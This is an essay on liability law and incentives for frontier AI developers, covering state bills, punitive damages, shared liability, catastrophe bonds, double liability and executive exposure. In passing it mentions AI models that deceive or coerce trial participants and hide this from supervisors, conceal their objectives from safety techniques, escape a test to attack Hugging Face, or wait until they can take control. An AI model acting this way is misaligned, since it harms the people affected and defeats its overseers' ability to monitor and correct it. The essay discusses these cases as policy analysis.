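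In May, Niedermeyer told the Senate that OpenAI did not support the shield. In testimony quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), she said the company had been silent about that provision and that some people had mistaken its silence for endorsement. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the text of SB 3444. Developers have to publish the protocol and report only if they want the shield, so without it the bill would have contained almost nothing for OpenAI to support.

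SB 3444 never got out of committee. The bill history in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) ends on 22 May, when the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee, where it had started. Lawmakers instead passed SB 315, which the newsletter Transformer described as a successor to SB 3261. OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315. The House passed it unanimously and five senators voted against it, according to the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July, and it takes effect in January 2027. Its requirements for safety frameworks and audits begin a year later.

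The new law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, keeps the yearly outside audits but drops the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. It penalises a company for breaking its own published safety framework, so a company that promises less has less to break. It gives victims no new right to sue, but it says that it does not limit their rights under existing law. In the case with 500 deaths, the possible outcomes are:

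| | Families' claim for carelessness | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence law alone | Up to $5 billion | None |
| SB 3444 | None | None |
| SB 3261 | Up to $5 billion | $1 million per violation |
| SB 315 (now law) | Up to $5 billion | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Illinois modelled SB 315 on two 2025 laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act has the same two-step cap as SB 315. These caps limit fines paid to the state but not the damages that victims can win. The fines are too small to deter a profitable launch, so ordinary lawsuits are still the main financial threat to a careless developer in all three states.

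### Trading protection for certified safety

The policy researcher Dean Ball makes a more careful case for a liability shield in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He proposes that a government commission should license private organisations to set safety standards. Developers could choose to join one of these organisations, which would audit them every year. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over other people's misuse of its models. It would lose that protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if it stopped meeting the standards.

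Ball argues that AI is a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. If a fraudster cheats thousands of people by phone, the victims can't sue the phone company. Intelligence has even more uses than a telephone, so almost any misuse of it is in some sense foreseeable, and a developer could be held liable for much of what its customers do. Lawsuits would also leave judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI to set the first safety standards, based on whichever accidents reached court. Victims would tend to sue the richest company involved rather than the one most at fault. Ball adds that a single bad ruling could set back American developers by months in their competition with China.

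He also points out that only about half of the money awarded in injury lawsuits reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. This supports a compensation fund more than it supports a shield. Ball's outline doesn't include a fund, so the families of the 500 would get nothing from a certified developer unless it had been grossly negligent.

The victims might never have needed compensation, though, because an independent certifier could have insisted on the thorough testing. Certification has an advantage over lawsuits when a company is overconfident or could do more harm than it can pay for. In the example, however, the company could pay, and the threat of a lawsuit already justified the testing. A liability shield weakens deterrence least when it covers only damages the company couldn't pay. But a company would gain little from such a shield,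 so it probably wouldn't accept much extra oversight to get it.

SB 3444 would have required far less of developers than Ball would, and in one respect it would have protected them more. Ball accepts that OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escaped during testing and began defrauding people. SB 3444 would have protected OpenAI from liability in that case if the damage was large enough and the company had met the bill's conditions.

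The leading companies could have met SB 3444's conditions with little extra effort. According to SB 3261's introductory findings, major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. SB 3444 would also have accepted compliance with a similar law in another state, so a developer already following California's rules might have qualified for protection from a $5 billion claim without doing anything new.

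Ball's scheme would demand much more, but companies may not need a liability shield to accept outside checks. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the compulsory yearly audits in SB 315 without one. Those auditors mostly check whether a company has kept its own promises, whereas Ball's certifiers would set the standards. Nobody knows whether the companies would accept that without protection from lawsuits.

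His comparison with electricity can also be used against his argument because, as he acknowledges, governments regulate many such industries heavily. Weil made a similar point about the nuclear liability cap, which exists alongside detailed safety rules that experts broadly understand. AI has no equivalent rules yet. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called SB 3444 a contender for the worst state AI bill ever and suggested requiring companies to carry insurance instead.

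### Could Congress override state liability?

Congress has not passed a law that overrides state liability for AI disasters. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, but that request has no legal force. A House draft in June would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported in September that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

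Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, which could bring a federal standard, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that the administration prefers light regulation and could veto any bill.

The wording of a federal law would matter a great deal to victims. It could replace state rules on audits and safety reports but leave negligence claims intact. If it also overrode those claims, the families of the 500 could lose their $5 billion case even if the law contained no explicit liability shield.

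## Making companies pay when the damage exceeds what they are worth

In the Illinois example, the developer could afford the $5 billion it might owe, so the threat of a lawsuit gave it a reason to test properly. For much larger disasters, the money would run out. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and possibly not "the insurance industry in the aggregate" either (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Insurers may also lack the expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

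Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that Anthropic's existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" either. The company has already had to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover. Sellers (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the cost of insuring Anthropic's directors and officers is rising and that the company has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. In a catastrophe, though, Anthropic could pay no more on these promises than the company is worth.

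Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so Anthropic's warning isn't a forecast. But the warning fits the history of nuclear power, where private insurers still cover only a small part of the damage from the worst accidents. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, had already doubted that insurers could cover AI catastrophes, because nobody knows how likely they are and nothing comparable has happened.

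### Punitive damages for accidents that could have been much worse

A court couldn't collect $50 trillion from a company that caused a catastrophe, but it could collect damages for a smaller accident with the same cause. Weil proposes using such cases to make companies pay for the catastrophes they risked. The company would compensate its victims and also pay punitive damages, which courts now mostly reserve for outrageous conduct.

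In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, or $10 million in total. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million.

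That award charges the company in full only if a smaller accident was bound to happen. Otherwise the company may get away with the risk and pay nothing, so the award has to be larger when an accident does happen:

punitive award = chance of catastrophe × its cost ÷ chance of a smaller accident.

Suppose a fault in a system has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $50 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $5 billion. If the same fault has a 1-in-10 chance of causing an accident that the company can pay for, the award for that accident must be $50 billion to make the company's expected payment equal the expected loss.

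| Chance of a smaller accident | Award needed | Share of an $800 billion company's value |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $5 billion | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10 | $50 billion | 6% |
| 1 in 100 | $500 billion | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5 trillion | 625% |

Anthropic could pay $50 billion out of the roughly $248 billion it expected to hold after its listing, but a developer worth $10 billion could not. With a one-in-ten chance of losing everything, the smaller developer would lose $1 billion on average. That is only a fifth of the expected damage, so the judgment-proof problem recurs on a smaller scale.

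Weil would require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models become more dangerous. A developer that could not find an affordable policy would have to raise enough capital to cover itself, or not deploy the model. Some states, including California and New York, forbid insurers to pay punitive damages, so lawmakers would have to change that rule too. The requirement would favour the largest companies, which is defensible if they are the only ones that can pay for the risks they take.

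Courts would have to change their current practice substantially. They normally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award a high multiple of the compensation. In the clinical trial the ratio is 200 to 1. Courts and legislatures could relax the requirement of malice or recklessness, but the limit on multiples comes partly from the constitutional right to due process, which a state law can't remove.

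The jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that never happened, and a tenfold error would turn a $50 billion award into $5 billion or $500 billion. Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly. A jury makes its estimate after the system has failed, when people know more about how it fails than a regulator could have known beforehand.

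A company might also prevent small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. For example, a $1 billion filter might halve the chance of a small accident but leave the chance of a catastrophe unchanged. If the award stays at $50 billion, the filter saves the company $2.5 billion on average, so it is worth buying. A court could remove this advantage by doubling the award, but only if it understood what the filter did. Weil acknowledges that the cheapest way to prevent small accidents may do less to prevent large ones, though he sees no strong reason to expect this.

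The proposal's main weakness is that some dangers may give no warning. An AI system that behaved well until it could take control would leave no earlier accident to sue over. This concern is harder to dismiss because, according to Nolan, Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which may make the company less able to measure how well aligned they are.

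There have been some warnings, however. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a model writing a computer worm that escapes during its developer's tests, and argued that the developer could be liable for the damage. Two years later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. Under Weil's rule, a jury hearing a lawsuit over the attack could consider what else the agents might have done.

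*The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) describes two further gaps. First, developers might move to countries with weaker rules, and victims elsewhere would struggle to collect from a company with no assets in their own country. Second, liability would do little if a government took over the leading companies, because governments are often immune from lawsuits and officials respond more to politics than to damages.

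### Making rivals pay the shortfall

Under Friedman's proposal for shared residual liability, a developer that caused a catastrophe would pay what it could, and the other frontier companies would cover the rest. American states already have a similar arrangement for insurance. When an insurer fails, the surviving insurers help pay its claims.

In the first worked example, the company could pay only $800 billion of the $10 trillion in damage. If four rivals worth a combined $3 trillion had to contribute their full value, victims would receive $3.8 trillion, which is still only 38% of their losses. The rivals would probably have less to give, because the disaster would reduce their value too.

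The scheme wouldn't directly change the first company's incentives. It would lose its $800 billion as before, so its shareholders would still accept a 20% risk. Any extra caution would have to come from its rivals. In the same example, $30 billion of testing would have cut the risk from 5% to 4%, but this was worth only $10 billion to the company's own shareholders. The rivals, with $3 trillion at stake, would gain another $30 billion. The five companies together would therefore benefit from paying for the testing, if they could agree on how to split the cost.

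Friedman expects companies to make agreements of this kind, with an exemption from antitrust law if necessary. They might share tools for controlling AI systems, require outside audits, or set up a jointly owned insurer that gives careful members better terms. Many of the largest American law firms insure one another in this way despite competing for clients.

He also hopes shared liability would slow the race between developers. In Tan's model, though, a shared loss gives a company no reason to wait if it is sure its rival will go ahead. Shared liability is more useful when companies can check on one another, since Abraham and colleagues found that a large enough shared loss can make mutual restraint stable.

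Each company's share would depend on how risky it is. Friedman suggests estimating this from factors such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue. These are easy to measure, but none of them falls when a company tests more thoroughly. Trout criticised the government's old nuclear insurance fees for the same reason.

If companies expect others to pay for their disasters, they may become less careful. Friedman would limit this moral hazard by making rivals pay only after the responsible company had run out of money. But he can imagine exceptions, such as a company about to make a major safety discovery. If it failed, its staff and technology might end up with someone less scrupulous, so its rivals' payments could be treated as loans to keep it alive. This exception would be hard to apply fairly, because almost any frontier company could argue that the world needed it to survive.

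Shared liability also depends on courts first finding someone liable. If a law like SB 3444 protected the responsible developer from liability, its rivals would have no damages to cover.

### Bonds that investors lose in a disaster

Catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes, could bring in money from outside the industry. Investors put money into a fund and receive a high rate of interest for a few years. If a disaster that meets the bond's definition happens in that time, they lose some or all of their money. Otherwise they get it back. Because the fund holds the money from the start, nobody has to collect it from a bankrupt company.

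AI developers could issue catastrophe bonds to raise money for victims of a disaster. Suppose the law required a developer to raise $20 billion this way, and investors demanded 3% a year more than they could earn on safe bonds. The cover would cost the developer $600 million a year. If the developer convinced investors that it had become safer and they accepted 1.5%, it would save $300 million a year. The price would also be public, showing how dangerous investors thought each company was. The law would have to require this cover, because companies that can't pay for the harm they do have little reason to buy it voluntarily.

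The bonds would reward a company for making a disaster less likely, but not for making it less severe. Investors would lose the same $20 billion whether the damage was $100 billion or $50 trillion. The fund should pay victims in addition to whatever the company owes them. If it paid what the company owes victims instead, the company would lose nothing in an accident that cost $20 billion.

Defining a disaster is difficult too. In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds. The bonds and some related contracts paid poor countries about $196 million in 2020, but only after the coronavirus had spread around the world, because the terms required an outbreak to last at least twelve weeks. With AI, investors and victims could also argue for years about whether a particular system had caused the harm.

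The main weakness of catastrophe bonds is the small size of the market. All the catastrophe bonds in the world were worth around $50 billion at the end of 2024, as much as the single award in the punitive damages example. Investors like these bonds partly because hurricanes rarely coincide with stock market crashes. An AI catastrophe might well cause a crash, so investors would probably charge more to cover it.

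### Charging for the risk in advance

Trout's proposal for government insurance, or indemnity, would charge companies a fee equal to the expected harm from each large training run, before anything went wrong. For a 1-in-10,000 chance of $50 trillion in damage, the fee would be $5 billion. A one-in-ten chance of paying a $50 billion award has the same expected cost, but the company would pay the fee whether or not it had a smaller accident first.

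Trout would use some of the money to support safety research that developers choose through quadratic financing, which favors projects that many companies want. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million, with $12 million of it coming from the fees. If one developer gave $4 million, the project would receive only that $4 million.

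Any company can use published safety research, so each has a reason to let others pay for it. Weil accepts that liability alone can't correct this, and suggests prizes and subsidies.

The fee itself is harder to defend. Weil compares it with a carbon tax, which works because a tonne of carbon dioxide does roughly the same harm whoever emits it. Nobody can estimate as confidently how much danger a particular decision at an AI company adds. Trout's surveys reward experts for answering honestly, but they can still all make the same mistake. A fee set before training also gives a developer no reason to take more care later, unless the government charges again at release.

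### If nobody is left to sue

These proposals differ most when the catastrophe is human extinction. At $1 million a life, a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction has an expected cost of $800 billion:

| Proposal | What could make a developer careful before a disaster | Would it still work against extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages | Awards for smaller accidents, and the expectation of them | Partly, if smaller accidents come first |
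| Shared residual liability | Pressure from rivals that expect to pay | No |
| Catastrophe bonds | A lower interest rate for safer companies | No |
| Government indemnity | A lower fee for safer training runs | Yes, if the government can estimate the risk |

Punitive damages would cover only part of the risk. If a smaller accident has a one-in-ten chance of happening, the award would have to be $8 trillion to match an expected harm of $800 billion. A company worth $800 billion could pay no more than that, so its average loss would be $80 billion, a tenth of the expected harm.

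If everyone dies, shared liability fails completely, because no court would exist to make the rivals pay. Catastrophe bonds also fail. Investors charge for the risk of losing money they could otherwise have spent, but they couldn't spend it after extinction anyway, so the risk of extinction would not raise the bonds' interest rate.

Only the fee reflects the full risk, and at $800 billion it would stop almost any company from going ahead. But if the experts put the chance of extinction at one in a million, the fee would be $8 billion, which a large company could easily pay. The government would in effect be deciding whether to allow the training run, based on an estimate that nobody could check.

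### Lawsuits or regulation?

If they had to choose, van der Merwe and colleagues would probably prefer regulation to lawsuits. They see lawsuits as a way to fill the gap until regulation is in place and to support it afterwards. Weil would rely mainly on liability and use regulation for what liability doesn't cover. He accepts, for example, that the release of open-source models may need direct rules. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI then rushed and caused a disaster, no court would make Meta pay.

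Weil argues that regulators know less about safety than the companies do. They can enforce established safety practices but can't easily make companies look for better ones, whereas a company that expects to pay for all the harm it does has a reason to look. Van der Merwe and colleagues reply, in effect, that courts are too slow and uncertain to create that expectation. Cases can take years, most end in a settlement that sets no precedent, and judges sometimes limit damages because they seem too large. Victims may also never find out that AI was involved, for example when someone's bank password is stolen.

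Like Trout, they worry that the companies most eager to deploy may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. Weil and Trout would both make insurance compulsory. If Anthropic is right about the insurance industry, however, the law could require only modest cover. Requiring more would effectively ban any company that couldn't cover itself.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale and one of the three authors of the 2024 article, has since taken the argument further. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence against the strict liability that Weil favours, partly because, as Shavell showed, it gives a company that could go bankrupt more reason to be careful. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose between three safety programmes. The last two columns add the cost of each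 programme to the expected cost of an accident:

| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's total under strict liability | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4,000 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

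The comprehensive programme would be best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. Under negligence, if the court requires the advanced programme, the developer complies, because complying costs $50 million and the basic programme has an expected cost of $60 million. But if the court requires the comprehensive programme, which costs $200 million, the developer is better off with the basic programme and a 1% chance of losing everything. So negligence helps in this example, but less than Ramakrishnan suggests. A company able to pay the whole $200 billion would choose the comprehensive programme under either rule.

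Ramakrishnan and Weil also disagree about models that are dangerous however carefully a company builds them. In a manuscript dated July 2026, Weil argued that negligence law can't deal with such cases because the company took every reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent. Courts have held drug makers negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that a model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have instead argued that they took reasonable care.

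His most serious objection is that liability of any kind may discourage a company from investigating dangers, because victims can use what it finds as evidence against it. This matters more for AI than for most products because the public depends heavily on developers to discover what their systems can do. Weil's punitive damages could make the problem worse. In the $50 billion example, an internal memo that raised the jury's estimate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 would raise the award from $5 billion to $50 billion.

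In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues suggested that strict liability might help with certain risks, since a company would owe compensation whether or not it had known about the danger. Ramakrishnan now thinks this would solve part of the problem at most. Evidence of guilt would still increase punitive damages, and under strict liability any proof that a product causes harm costs the company more. A developer might even prefer to publish a model openly, although that is riskier, because victims of a cyberattack would find it harder to prove which model the attackers had used.

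Weil did not answer this point directly in his reply to the 2024 article. His argument that strict liability rewards companies for finding new precautions is a partial answer, because a company can't fix a danger it hasn't found. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the danger. A company gains by looking for dangers that are cheap to fix, but it may prefer not to know about those with no known solution, which are the ones the public most needs to hear about.

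Liability can also make a company more reckless after an accident. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has caused enormous harm and expects to go bankrupt when the court case ends. It has little left to lose, so it may launch a dangerous new system in the hope of earning enough to survive. If the $800 billion company in the worked example expected to owe $700 billion, its shareholders' break-even risk for the next launch would rise from 20% to 67%. A $50 billion award would raise it only to about 21%, so this is mainly a problem with awards close to the company's full value.

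To discourage developers from staying ignorant of risks, Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer that loses a lawsuit should pay extra damages if it had not tried to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent experts to look for dangers. Companies would pay these penalties only after someone was hurt, so he also wants regulators or neutral experts to check in advance that developers are investigating the risks. And since a bankrupt company can't pay extra damages, he proposes that its officers and directors be personally liable after some catastrophes.

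## Making executives, staff and shareholders bear losses themselves

Personal exposure means that executives, staff or shareholders lose their own money or liberty if their company causes harm. For about seventy years, American law imposed it on everyone who owned shares in a national bank. If the bank failed, its shareholders lost their investment and could then owe as much again. Newer rules delay bankers' bonuses, reclaim pay or make managers liable to imprisonment. Ramakrishnan proposes making a bankrupt developer's officers and directors pay some of its damages themselves.

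### Double liability at American banks

Under the double liability rule that Congress adopted for national banks in 1864, if a failed bank's assets could not cover its debts, its shareholders owed up to the par value of their shares (the face amount, often $100 per share). They did not have to cover for fellow shareholders who could not pay. Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (2021), quote Senator John Sherman, one of the system's architects, who wanted to "prevent the stockholders and directors of a bank from engaging in hazardous operations". By 1929, 38 states had the same rule or a stricter one for banks they chartered (Mitchener and Richardson, *Does “Skin in the Game” Reduce Risk Taking?*, 2013).

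The owners of the bank in the earlier example had $4 billion at stake and could gain $4 billion from a gamble. With limited liability, they would accept up to a 50% chance of failure. If they had another $4 billion to lose, they would accept up to 33%. They would still take the original gamble, which had only a 10% chance of failure.

Double liability applied to the people who made a bank's decisions, because federal law required every director of a national bank to own at least $1,000 of its stock at par value. In Iowa, each director of a larger state bank had to own 5% of its shares. Between 1865 and 1934, double liability recovered $68.4 million, about 28% of what creditors lost in failed national banks. Shareholders paid a little over half of what they owed (Hendrickson 2014, *Contingent Liability, Capital Requirements, and Financial Reform*).

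Double liability did not survive the Depression. Many shareholders were themselves insolvent by the time they were billed. Others had inherited a few shares or bought them during the 1920s boom, and had no influence over the bank. The threat of a bill also discouraged people from buying bank shares just when banks needed new capital. In 1933 Congress exempted newly issued national bank shares and created federal deposit insurance. From July 1937 national banks could also end double liability on their older shares after giving six months' notice.

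### Did double liability make banks safer?

Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, compared states with and without double liability between 1892 and 1930. In normal years, banks in double-liability states failed less often and held more capital and more assets they could sell quickly. In banking crises, especially in 1930, they failed more often. One possible reason is that shareholders pay only after a bank has failed, so the rule gives the bank no extra money to survive a panic. Comparisons between states can also mislead, since a collapse in crop prices would ruin banks in a farming state under any liability rule.

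Aldunate and colleagues reduced this problem by studying about 4,200 individual banks during the Depression. They compared banks of similar size in neighbouring states that had different liability rules but belonged to the same Federal Reserve district. They also checked the results against national banks, which had double liability everywhere. Banks with limited liability got into serious trouble 29% more often, and were 20% more likely to close for good and 69% more likely to be taken over.

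Put the other way round, double liability was associated with about 22% less trouble, a useful but not dramatic improvement. In 1928 the two groups of banks had borrowed to a similar extent and held similar amounts of cash. The double-liability banks may have made safer loans, or gambled less once they began losing money. Their depositors may also have been slower to panic.

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) used changes in New England marriage law to study what managers stood to lose. Traditionally, a wife's money became her husband's, so his creditors could take it. New laws protected her property from his creditors, but only for couples who married afterwards. Suppose two bankers each had $10,000 and a wife with $15,000. If their banks ruined them, the one who married before the law could lose $25,000, while the one who married after it could lose only $10,000.

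Between 1867 and 1880, banks whose managers had married after such a law borrowed more, took longer to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Managers who married later may have been younger, which could explain some of the difference. But the effects were largest among managers whose liability had fallen most, which age alone would not explain. This is probably the best historical evidence that executives take fewer risks when their own households would bear the losses.

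The evidence on borrowing is less consistent. Mitchener and Richardson found that banks with double liability borrowed less between 1910 and 1955, whereas *Double Liability at Early American Banks* (Bodenhorn, 2015) found that greater shareholder liability led banks to borrow more. Depositors may lend more readily when they know that shareholders will help repay them, which can offset some of the shareholders' caution.

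### Would the shares move to people who cannot pay?

If double liability applied to the AI company in the first worked example, shareholders could lose $1.6 trillion instead of $800 billion. Their break-even risk would fall from 20% to 11%, still almost four times society's 2.9%. It would fall to society's level only if they stood to lose about $6.7 trillion, more than eight times what the company was worth. Lawmakers would also need to base what shareholders owe on something other than par value, which American technology companies now usually set at a tiny fraction of a cent.

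Hansmann and Kraakman's 1991 proposal would remove the ceiling by making shareholders pay all unpaid damages in proportion to their holdings. After the $10 trillion disaster, the owner of 1% of the company would owe $92 billion. Critics reply that the shares would move to owners who could not pay. A shell company with no other assets would outbid an investor rich enough to pay the damages. If the launch goes ahead, a 1% stake is worth $9.5 billion on average to the shell company but only $4.9 billion to the investor, because a 5% chance of owing $92 billion costs her $4.6 billion on average.

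Aldunate and colleagues note that historical studies of banks do not support this worry. But bank shareholders could owe no more than the par value of their shares, so they had much less reason to sell them to someone without money. Hansmann and Kraakman would hold liable whoever owned the shares when managers first realised that large claims were likely, which would make it harder to escape by selling at the last minute. A wealthy investor could still sell years earlier or never buy the shares.

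Two law professors, Joseph Grundfest and Janet Cooper Alexander, defended limited liability. Grundfest argued that financial markets would find ways around unlimited shareholder liability. Alexander argued that a state could not easily impose it on shareholders who lived elsewhere, though Congress could. Hansmann and Kraakman answered Alexander's objections in *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability* (1992).

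In an AI company, the people charged for losses would often have little control over the company or too little money to pay. Anthropic's ordinary shareholders have almost no say in its decisions, much like the people who inherited bank shares. Its founders do have a say, but they may be unable to pay. Dario Amodei's stake was worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and if most of his wealth is in those shares, their collapse would leave him little to pay another $20 billion.

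Romano, Enriques and Macey, in *Extended Shareholder Liability for Systemically Important Financial Institutions*, nevertheless want to revive a form of double liability for the largest financial firms. They think these firms are too complex for regulators to control only by restricting their activities, so the law should give owners less reason to push for risk. Frontier AI companies are at least as hard for outsiders to understand.

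### Deferred pay, clawbacks and debt-like pay

After 2008, regulators concentrated on the people who run banks, using deferred pay and clawbacks. A bank that defers pay awards a bonus now but pays it over several years, and can cancel the unpaid part if the business goes wrong. A clawback lets the bank demand back money it has already paid. British banks must be able to claw back bonuses for at least seven years. In 2025 the regulators cut the longest deferral period for senior bankers in Britain from eight years to four, to make British banks more competitive.

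American stock exchanges have required clawbacks since 2023, and the rule now covers Anthropic's executives. If a listed company has to correct its accounts, it must recover any bonuses from the previous three years that depended on the wrong figures, even from executives who did nothing wrong. The rule does not require companies to recover bonuses because of a catastrophe.

Aldunate and colleagues think their results support deferral and clawbacks, since bank managers in the Depression usually owned large stakes. Deferral discourages gambling less if the company pays the bonus in shares, because shares also reward a gamble that succeeds. Debt-like pay avoids this. For example, an executive might have $10 million in an outside account that she loses if the company fails. She never gets more than that sum plus interest, however well the company does, so she has more reason to keep it alive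 than to make it enormous. In 2010 the Squam Lake Group, economists who proposed reforms after the financial crisis, recommended that banks withhold a fixed amount of pay in this way.

Since 2016, Britain has also required each senior manager at a bank to have a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in one manager's area, regulators can fine or ban that manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to collapse can go to prison for up to seven years. The fines can be modest, though. In 2023, a regulator fined the former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620 over a 2018 move to a new computer system that locked many customers out of their accounts.

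A similar regime could require an AI company to name the manager responsible for keeping models isolated during tests. Under that rule, the manager at OpenAI would have had to justify or overrule the staff's advice that the test behind the Hugging Face attack did not have to be stopped.

### The lawsuit against Fukushima's executives

A larger damages award does not further deter someone who would already lose everything. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former heads of TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima plant, to pay the company 13.32 trillion yen, about $97 billion, for failing to prepare for a tsunami. Fortune (2022) reported that 48 shareholders had brought the case. If each executive had $10 million (an invented figure), an award of $40 million would have taken all they had, and the remaining $96.96 billion would not have deterred them further.

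In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the award, which was probably the largest ever in a Japanese civil case (AFP, *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses*, 2025). A government assessment in 2002 had warned of large earthquakes, but the court found that nobody could have foreseen a tsunami of that size (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*, 2025). The judges did not regard experts' long-term predictions as "pressing data" that called for immediate safety measures (MarketBeat, *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster*, 2025). The shareholders said they would appeal. In March 2025, Japan's Supreme Court had cleared two of the executives of manslaughter (CNIC, *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*).

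Hamabe, in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, asks how much liability directors should bear for accidents that are extremely unlikely but extremely damaging. A smaller penalty that courts would probably impose can deter directors as much as a huge one that they probably would not. For a director with $10 million, a 1% chance of a $97 billion award costs $100,000 on average, because she can lose only what she has. A 10% chance of a $1 million award costs the same on average, and she could pay it in full.

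AI executives would find it harder to argue that nobody foresaw the danger. Anthropic's prospectus lists human extinction among the risks to investors. But TEPCO's managers also had a general warning, and the High Court required a more specific one. An executive who has often said that AI could kill everyone might still persuade a judge that no one could have predicted how a particular model failed.

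### Proposals for AI companies

Early versions of SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI safety, would have exposed individuals to criminal charges by requiring developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Amendments in August 2024 removed the perjury penalty, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month.

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for states from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. It would make frontier developers pay for catastrophes whether or not they were careless. These include harm that kills at least 100 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage within a year. The bill defines "developer" to include any person who controls one through "day-to-day managerial authority" over building or releasing models. The drafters may have been thinking of parent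 companies, but the wording could cover a chief executive.

The bill exempts passive investors and board members without that authority. It would therefore make the decision-makers liable, but not the small shareholders who made double liability unpopular. But it has the same flaw as the Fukushima award, because a chief executive would be no more afraid of owing $10 trillion than of owing everything she had.

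Other proposals rely on criminal law. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, a 2026 statement of principles, calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for harmful systems, according to AI Productivity. An article in Tech Policy Press argues for prosecuting the companies themselves, describing a conviction as a way to reach "the shareholders whose capital is at risk" and the officers whose careers depend on the company.

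The threat of prison could deter an executive who is too rich to mind losing money, but prosecutors usually have to prove what she knew or intended. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that often no individual at a technology company intends or foresees the harm that an AI agent does. It suggests treating a company with a poor safety culture and inadequate testing as reckless, even if none of its leaders meant to commit a crime. This would make convictions easier, but fining a company that the disaster had already bankrupted would punish no one. Britain's approach of naming a responsible manager in advance seems more promising, because that person has a reason to act before an accident happens.

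Nobody seems to have published a detailed scheme for staff at AI companies to forfeit shares after a safety failure. The lock-ups that usually stop employees from selling after a stock-market listing last about six months. They exist to prevent too many shares being sold at once, and are much too short for a danger that could take years to appear.

### Indemnities and directors' insurance

Companies can remove much of this exposure by promising to pay executives' damages and legal costs. Delaware law allows this when outsiders sue, if the executive acted in good faith and reasonably believed she was serving the company's interests. A sincerely optimistic executive could often meet that test. Companies can also buy insurance for their directors and officers, even against claims that the company itself is not allowed to pay.

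After a $5 billion accident, Anthropic could pay any damages its executives owed, and they might lose nothing. If a disaster bankrupted the company, they would have to rely on insurance, and directors' policies often exclude claims for deaths and injuries. Such indemnities therefore weaken deterrence most for accidents that the company survives.

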